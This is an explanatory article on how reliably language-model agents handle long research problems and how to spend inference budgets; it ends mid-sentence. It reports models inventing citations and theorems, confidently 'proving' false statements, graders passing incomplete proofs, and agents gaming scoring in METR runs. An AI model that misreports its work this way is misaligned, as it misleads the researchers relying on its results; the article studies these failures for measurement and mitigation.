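# Reliability and inference budgets of language-model agents on long research problems

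## What a long research problem asks of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Mathematicians, computer scientists and AI companies use agents to look for proofs of new theorems and to design and run machine-learning experiments. This work takes many steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent that gets most single steps right may still deliver a wrong result. Whoever runs the agent also has to decide how much computation to use, and on what. The inference budget is the computation used to run trained models on a problem, measured in tokens, model calls, dollars or hours.

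### Tokens, calls and prices

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* illustrates one step with the phrase "Every effort moves you". The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the phrase. A decoding program turns the scores into probabilities, then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks a comma, the comma is added to the phrase, and the model scores every token again as a continuation of the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special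 end-of-text token or reaches a limit.

Because of the random draw, the same model can give a right answer to a question on one attempt and a wrong one on another, which is why a second attempt can help. The model produces tokens one at a time and cannot start on token 1,001 before token 1,000 exists, so a long answer takes a long time even if more processors are available. An early mistake also stays in the text from which the model computes everything after it.

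A call is one request to a model, which takes in text and generates more until it stops. Each model has limits on the length of its input and output. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists them as 922,000 tokens in and 128,000 tokens out. By the estimate above, 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, but the reader may see far fewer. Current models generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and OpenAI counts and bills these as output.

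Providers charge several times more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A call that reads a 25,000-token paper and generates 30,000 tokens of reasoning and proof therefore costs 20 cents for input and $1.20 for output. Prices also differ widely between models. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens at $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.20 for the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, so one long answer from Astra costs about as much as forty of the same length from Luna.

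### How a scaffold turns calls into an agent

A model call by itself can only return text. The program around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), determines which calls to make, what input each call gets and what happens to the output. In a simple scaffold, the first call contains the task and a list of tools, such as a Python interpreter and a search engine for papers. The model's output names a tool and the input to give it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the work so far and calls the model again with the longer record. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the budget runs out. More elaborate scaffolds give different calls different jobs. For example, one call drafts a proof, and another is given the draft and told only to find a mistake in it.

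Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score always measures the model and the scaffold together. The guide also warns that mistakes can spread and compound over many turns, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

The loop also adds to the cost of a run, because every call sends the whole record again. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and makes 100 calls, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of output to the record. It writes 200,000 tokens, which cost $8 at the Fable 5.2 price. Over the same calls it reads 10.9 million tokens, which would cost $87 at the full input price. Caching removes most of this reading cost. The provider keeps its intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, and Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens to reuse them. With nearly all of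 the record in the cache, the reading costs about $4, leaving aside any fee for storing it. A cost estimate based only on output tokens, or only on the number of calls, can therefore be wrong for a long run.

### Competition problems and research problems

Language models have solved problems at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. An Olympiad problem fits in a few lines and explains all its terms. The people who set it know that a strong student can solve it within hours. The solver can assume the statement is true, and the proof usually fills a page or two.

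*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 proof tasks from papers in theoretical computer science, gives two reasons why competition problems are a poor stand-in for research theorems. First, research theorems depend on specialised definitions, notation and earlier lemmas (intermediate results proved on the way to a theorem). Second, a research proof often requires a structure of connected results, while a competition problem may need only one clever idea.

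Their benchmark lets experimenters adjust this difference. In their example, Theorem T states that a certain algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The proof of T uses Lemma C, which puts an upper bound on a sequence of numbers, and the proof of C uses Lemmas A and B. In the easy version, the model receives all three lemmas and only has to combine them. In a harder version, the experimenters delete Lemma C, so the model has to work out that it needs a bound of this type, state it correctly and prove it before it can prove T. If they delete every lemma, the model faces roughly the same problem as the researchers who first proved T, except that those researchers did not yet know that T was true.

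Someone working on an open conjecture may be trying to prove something false, and models have been poor at noticing this. Paparas and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a 2025 test made of true mathematical statements changed into plausible false ones. Even the leading models of the time tried to prove the false versions in 29 to 70% of cases.

Even when the statement to be proved is true, the agent does not know in advance how to prove it. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a many-agent system from Google Research for long problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and starts with the difficulties such a system has to handle. A promising strategy can fail because its central lemma is false. A proof may have several hard parts that depend on one another, so that repairing one section changes what a later section has to establish. Definitions and assumptions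 have to stay the same over many pages, and later sections may reuse an unsupported step and carry the error through the rest of the proof. The full argument may also be too long for a single response. Failed work is still useful if someone records it precisely, for example by giving the counterexample to a lemma rather than only the verdict "wrong", so that the next attempt can avoid the same mistake.

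*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes experimental research as a loop: propose a hypothesis, design an experiment that a computer can run, test the hypothesis against the results, and revise one's beliefs. It builds tasks from recent machine-learning papers by keeping the data, evaluation code and older baseline methods, and removing the new method that each paper introduced. In one task, the agent has to find a better way of splitting materials-science text into tokens, as measured by scores on 12 sub-tasks, within 12 hours and $10 of model calls. The evaluation code returns a score, which is feedback that an agent trying to prove a theorem often lacks. But getting that score takes computing time, and the agent can use up hours on a weak idea before finding out that it is weak.

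### Attempts, coverage and consistency

An attempt, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one run at a problem, or part of one, from a given starting point. It may consist of a single model call or thousands. Its output is called a candidate and may be a strategy, a lemma, a proof or a program. Attempts are parallel when none of them has access to the others' work.

Suppose that a solver is right 60% of the time on some task, and that it makes three independent attempts. All three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. In the remaining 93.6% of cases at least one attempt is right. This figure is the coverage, which papers write as pass@k for k attempts. All three attempts are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and this is the consistency, written pass^k. In general, for a solver with success rate *p*:

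- coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- consistency = *p*^*k*

If a solver succeeds on 60% of its attempts, ten attempts give it a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (coverage) and a 0.6% chance of succeeding every time (consistency). Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the model misreads the task in the same way every time, ten attempts are little more likely to produce a success than one.

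Anthropic recommends coverage for tools where one success is enough, and consistency for agents that customers expect to work every time. Research needs both. An agent looking for a proof strategy needs only one good idea among fifty bad ones. But if a theorem depends on three lemmas and the agent has a 60% chance of proving each, a single attempt at each lemma produces a complete proof only 21.6% of the time.

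Coverage of 93.6% means that the three candidates very probably include a right one, but the solver still has to choose which to submit without knowing the true answer, a step called selection. Choosing at random brings its chance of being right back to 60%. To do better, it needs a verifier, which is a model, program or person that judges whether a candidate is right.

Verifiers differ greatly in the information they can use. The TCS-Bench verifier calls a cheap model four times and accepts a proof if at least three verdicts are favourable. Paparas and colleagues report that it agrees with human experts on more than 90% of the proofs they labelled. However, the verifier is given the published proof, which does not exist for an open problem.

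Mathematics has one much stricter verifier, the programming language Lean. People or models can write a theorem and its proof in Lean precisely enough for a computer to check whether every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians had in mind, so experts still have to examine the statement, as Yates notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

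### Three ways to spend a budget

One way to use more compute on a problem is to let the model think longer within a single attempt. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes an effort setting that developers can use to make a model generate more or fewer reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. Some models can also reason between tool calls. Longer thinking gives the model room to try alternatives and backtrack from a bad step. But it takes time, because the model generates tokens one after another, and the model may use them all on an approach that could never have worked. OpenAI advises developers to use the very high setting only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

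Another way to use a larger inference budget is to make more attempts. They can run in parallel, so ten can finish in the time the slowest one takes, and a bad start in one does not carry over to the others. More attempts raise coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, but how much of this gain remains in the final answers depends on how reliably a correct attempt can be selected.

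The agent can use the rest of the budget to check its work by making model calls that look for errors, repeating experiments, or translating the proof into Lean. Even if a check adds no new idea, it can keep the agent from returning a wrong candidate. If it finds the exact step where an argument fails, the next attempt can start by repairing that step.

Proof attempts and checks come out of the same budget. At $1.40 for a long call, $14 buys ten attempts with no checks, or five attempts with one check each if a check costs as much as an attempt. Which is better depends on how often the solver is right and how often the verifier is wrong, and for an open problem nobody knows either rate beforehand.

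### Famous proofs and ordinary theorems

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean proof-checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). But *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested strong public models on 398 theorems from new papers in theoretical computer science and found much lower reliability. With a single call per theorem, the best model proved 6.8% of them, and even the best scaffold left about three-quarters unproved after five runs.

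This is only one benchmark, and it is a hard one because it withholds the source papers' lemmas. On TCS-Bench, which supplies many of the intermediate results, GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% of the theorems. The gap between the scores is consistent with the view that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right intermediate steps. But it doesn't measure the effect of withholding the lemmas, because the two benchmarks also use different papers, graders and model versions.

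Success on a famous open problem is judged differently from success on a benchmark. The Riemann hypothesis needs to be proved only once, and the people who want a proof can keep funding attempts and checks for as long as they see a chance. In a benchmark, the budget is fixed in advance, every theorem counts equally, and each failure lowers the score.

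## How small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. In general, for *n* steps with a success rate of *p* each:

- success over the whole task = *p*^*n*

This is the formula for consistency again, applied to the different steps of one task instead of repeated attempts at the same one.

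Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how long a task an agent can complete. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. Two agents with these accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet the second can handle tasks ten times as long. Short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slow while the length of feasible tasks is growing fast.

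### Catching errors along the way

So far every error has been final. In practice agents run tests, reread drafts and go back. Let *e* be the error rate per step, and let *d* be the share of errors that the agent catches and fixes before they do any damage. The error rate that matters falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *d*), and the formula becomes:

- success over the whole task = (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

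For an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps, repair has this effect:

| Share of errors caught and fixed | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 60.6% | 138 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 81.9% | 346 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90.5% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 |

The basic reason to spend part of the inference budget on checks is that catching nine in ten errors helps as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many.

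The formula overstates the benefit of checking, though, because it assumes that a check never damages a correct step and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose one check catches 80% of errors and the agent adds an equally good second one. If the two miss errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, and success over 100 steps rises to 96%. If they miss the same errors, as two calls to the same model may well do, the second check adds nothing and success stays at 82%.

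### Measuring tasks in human time

*p*^*n* is hard to apply to a real agent because it is unclear what counts as a step. It could be a token, a tool call or a lemma. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then makes six independent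 runs at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time grows. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve crosses those success rates.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often need less. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

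In early 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates. The first four rows below come from those estimates, and the last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
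| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its revised figures for the first four models may differ from these. On the enlarged suite, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

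The intervals get wider down the table because the suite has few tasks left that the best models fail. To locate the point where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When a model solves nearly everything, the location of the 50% point depends on a handful of long tasks with estimated lengths. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

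In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

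Even well inside the suite's range, a time horizon estimate depends considerably on the tasks and on how METR times them. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the suite. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

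### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon *H* is its half-life:

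- success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

This is the same as *p*^*n*, but with minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon *H* (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and that the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times *H*. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes.

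Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord quotes a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19 minutes. For GPT-5, METR's original figures, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 44 minutes. METR's first paper on these horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about a third.

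A likely reason, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length may not be equally hard for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each task. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes, because it fails many of the hard tasks early, but doesn't reach 50% until about 91 minutes, because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. The ratio of the two times is 0.22, which is within METR's range.

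METR has direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, nearly all these tasks would have had mixed results. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

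In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that risk is constant. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its shape parameter is 1 if risk is constant and lower if risk falls as the task goes on. For AI agents the parameter was about 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon. That is closer to GPT-5's measured ratio of 0.18 than the half-life model's prediction.

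But a pool of easy and hard tasks produces the same falling risk, because the tasks an agent still passes at great lengths are mostly the easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether risk falls during a task, and uses repeated runs to learn more. If risk is constant within each task, passing a task twice is as hard as passing a single run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long. In METR's data, the typical leading model passes a task twice about as often as it passes a single run of a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers the model's chance of success more than requiring it to pass the original task twice.

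The result could mean that the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if one error led to others, or that difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time. Zhao's data cannot distinguish between these explanations or verify the assumptions behind the result. When Zhao keeps only the tasks in the newer suite for which METR timed people, the effect is not statistically clear for any of the ten leading models. Still, the analysis undermines the conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

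The choice of curve matters most at very high reliability. For an agent with GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives seven seconds. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

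### Errors in plain execution

To rule out harder ideas as the reason models fail at long tasks, Sinha and colleagues built a task that supplies the plan and all the knowledge, so the model only has to execute. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

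When the models had to answer without reasoning beforehand, most were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point. The accuracy per turn, *p*, fell as the runs went on.

Either the length of the record or the errors in it could explain the fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still close to perfect at that turn. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and argue that a model trained to produce the most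 likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-ridden text with more errors. Larger models handled long records better but were no less susceptible to errors in them.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Those that generate reasoning tokens before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong record of earlier turns as with a correct one. For models that did not reason, deleting earlier turns also helped, while telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

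Reasoning also let models do much longer sums in a single turn. Even very large models failed at more than about six additions without it. Among models using reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the *p*^*n* formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in roughly 10,000 steps and Gemini's to one in about 540.

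It is less clear whether the newest models still make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Today's leading models reason before they answer, which on this evidence should keep a list of wrong totals from causing further errors. A research agent's record contains errors of a different sort, such as a false lemma that the agent treats as proved. Reasoning about the next step does not protect the agent if it uses the lemma without rechecking it. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

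*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar decline, but in nine small or older models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Shortening the record made these models fail sooner, probably because they lost intermediate results they still needed. Together, the two studies suggest that a scaffold should remove known mistakes from the record and keep the rest of the work.

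### Ten models on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested less artificial work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted them into four groups by estimated human time, and gave them to ten open models. Each model made three runs at each task with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate of a single run was:

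| Human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.9% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| over 2 hours | 52.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% |

All ten models, including the newest and strongest, did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. But their success rates fell far less than they would if the risk of failure were constant for each minute a task takes a human. The half-life model, which assumes that constant risk, predicts that an agent that succeeds on 76.3% of five-minute tasks will succeed on about 0.15% of two-hour tasks, but these models averaged 52%.

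With credit given for partly finished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Much of this difference comes from how many steps the tasks require. Reading fifty pages takes a person an hour, but an agent can do it in a single step. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may therefore need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same human length needs 15 to 25.

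Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than *p*^*n*, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. They illustrate this with two of the weaker models. If tasks in the third group have about four times as many steps as those in the first, the formula predicts that Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33% of them, but it succeeded on only 22%. For DeepSeek V3, the formula predicts 74%, but the model achieved 85%. The study therefore supports the claim that reliability falls as tasks get longer, but not that it generally falls faster than the formula predicts. The researchers also stopped each run once it had used 120,000 input tokens, so some long tasks may have failed because the agent ran out of tokens.

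### Dependent steps, recovery and harmless errors

If errors are independent, never repaired and always fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance of completing a 100-step task. All three assumptions are wrong for real agents, mostly in ways that make long tasks easier than this calculation implies.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right solves 37% of 100-step problems. Suppose instead that it gets 99.9% of steps right on nine problems out of ten, and 90.9% on the tenth because it has misunderstood something basic. Its average is still 99%, but it now solves 81% of the problems, since most of the errors fall on a problem it was going to fail anyway. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to success on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

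Self-conditioning is another kind of dependence. It matters only when the agent could recover from its first error, because if that error is fatal, later ones make no difference. A record full of mistakes makes recovery less likely, which in the formula means a lower *d* and a higher *e* for the rest of the run.

People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, human success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant risk of failure would have reduced it to about 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

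Many errors also do no harm. An agent may mistype a command and get an error message, or spend an hour on a lemma that the final proof never uses. Suppose half of the errors in the 1% example are harmless and the agent fixes 80% of the others. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance of success over 100 steps is 90.5%. Success in a long research attempt therefore depends on how often an error both matters and goes unnoticed. A plausible false lemma is harder to notice than a program crash.

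METR's horizons come mostly from tasks where a program can check the outcome and agents can often run tests as they go. These horizons probably overstate what the same agents can do where feedback is poor. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

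## Where research attempts go wrong

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose an approach that could not work or proved the wrong statement. A per-step error rate does not count these failures.

Many of the best-documented cases come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the June 2026 round, in which four systems attempted ten problems and expert referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. One system was GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, with a single prompt. The other three were scaffolds. ProofCouncil and a scaffold from UCLA relied mainly on the same model, and Princeton's Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, meaning one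 that needed at most minor revisions.

Systems have improved since June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven of the October round's ten new problems right and ProofCouncil got nine. The June answers are therefore a better guide to how systems fail than to how often they fail now.

### Choosing a route

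Even when a problem is stated precisely, the solver still has to find a route to a proof. One First Proof problem concerned an equation for a quantity that changes under random noise. The hard part was to show that only one probability distribution stays the same as the quantity evolves. ProofCouncil used the stochastic sewing lemma to control the difficult term, and its proof was correct and different from the human one. UCLA's scaffold listed several conditions that would each have been enough, but did not show that the equation met any of them. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own relied on a theorem that it had misquoted. All three systems used the same main model, so the model could carry out the successful argument, but only ProofCouncil's answer used it. Each system had only one run, so luck may explain the difference as well as the scaffold does.

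A poor approach can look like progress for a long time. On a problem in metric geometry, which no system came close to solving, ProofCouncil went somewhat beyond the existing literature and then reduced the theorem to a complicated inequality. The referees saw no reason to think the inequality was true, or easier to prove than the theorem. The steps were valid but only moved the difficulty from the theorem to the inequality. Lin and colleagues try to prevent this by having their system compare strategies before it writes any proof, instead of drafting around the first plausible idea. For each strategy, the system has to state which claims are still conjectures and where the main difficulty lies.

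### Building on a false lemma

Another First Proof problem asked which probabilities make an inequality about weighted sums of random yes-or-no outcomes always hold. UCLA's scaffold and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own each reduced the main case to two lemmas. The referees did not object to the logic of either reduction, but they constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. They also noted that even a slightly weaker version of one of GPT-5.5 Pro's lemmas would settle a form of a conjecture that is still open. Both answers attributed their lemmas to papers that do not contain them.

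A checker that verifies only whether each step follows from the ones before it will pass most of a proof built on a false lemma. It is better to test a lemma when it first appears, before anything depends on it, and the test can take very little work. Momus began its answer to the metric-geometry problem with two false inequalities. A referee pointed out that enlarging the objects by a factor *c* multiplies the left sides by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every size.

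GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. OpenAI's prompt told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged the invention. ProofCouncil's answer, by contrast, made it very clear that it had not proved the statement.

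### Drift over a long proof

Over many pages, the meaning of a term, the conditions on a result or even the theorem itself can change unintentionally. The theorem that GPT-5.5 Pro misquoted in the noise problem establishes a property "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero, but the model used it as if the property held everywhere. This gap would be hard for a non-expert to spot, and closing it was the main difficulty of the problem.

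In their instructions to solvers on TCS-Bench, Paparas and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in proofs, applying a property defined for an algorithm's "outer queries" to all its queries. The mistake is easy to miss because the symbols for the two sets look alike and the definition may be several pages back.

When a scaffold has different model calls write different sections of a proof, the sections may not fit together, even if each is correct under its own reading of a definition. A reviewer may also accept a section on a condition that later sections ignore. Lin and colleagues therefore add a verifier that checks the assembled proof against the original problem. Lean prevents drift in meaning within a proof, since every term keeps its formal definition.

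An attempt can also drift from the question it was meant to answer. UCLA's answer to the metric-geometry problem gave a long proof of a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A line-by-line check of the proof would not reveal that the theorem doesn't answer the question.

### Trying to prove a false statement

Momus tried to prove a negative answer to a First Proof problem in computability theory, but the correct answer was positive. It also added an unnecessary assumption and spent most of its response verifying it. Any agent working on an open problem repeatedly risks trying to prove something false, because it has to make up its own lemmas and some will be wrong.

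The 29 to 70% range given earlier comes from *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025). For that paper, a model altered problems from 2025 competitions, and a former Olympiad medallist then revised or discarded the results, leaving 504 false statements. In one example, the original problem asks for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.

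Models were more likely to "prove" false statements when the original problem was too hard for them. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of a proof problem 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original, and 47.7% of the time when it could not. The difference was much smaller for some other models, but all of them did worse on problems they could not solve. This is a concern for research, where most problems are ones that the model cannot yet solve.

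Newer rates come from BrokenArXiv, a test described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Models are asked to prove 87 false statements, each an altered version of a result announced in the abstract of a recent research paper. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it cannot prove it. The right-hand column below gives the same models' scores on a companion test of research questions with definite answers.

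| Model | Claimed to prove the false statement | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

These rates predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and they are not comparable with those from BrokenMath, which used competition problems. But they suggest that the tendency toward false proofs is partly separate from mathematical ability. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on the research questions, yet Gemini's rate of false proofs was far higher. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rate fell by more than half while the score on research questions rose by seven points.

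*Euston* (2026) attributes the habit to training, which rewards a model for producing an answer but not for abstaining. It also warns that a model could get a perfect score on a test made only of false statements by always refusing. A fair test mixes true and false versions of the same statements. Some recent systems do withhold answers. In First Proof's October round, Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

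### When solver and checker share a mistake

Many scaffolds have one model call write a proof and another grade it, then return the criticisms to the solver and repeat. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this loop gets stuck. In a cognitive plateau, the grader keeps finding flaws and the solver cannot fix them all, so the grade stays low. In a cognitive well, the loop settles on a wrong proof that both solver and grader rate as basically correct. The grader is usually the same model as the solver, and each revision removes the flaws the grader detected, so those that remain tend to be ones it cannot detect.

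On 28 of 30 hard competition problems, an older pipeline by Huang and Yang produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the grader's errors to a loophole in its prompt. One solution included an explicit statement that it was incomplete, and the grader still passed it five times in a row. The result therefore reflects a badly written prompt as well as any tendency of the solver and grader to miss the same errors.

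Their remedy takes the doubtful claims out of the proof and tests each one separately:

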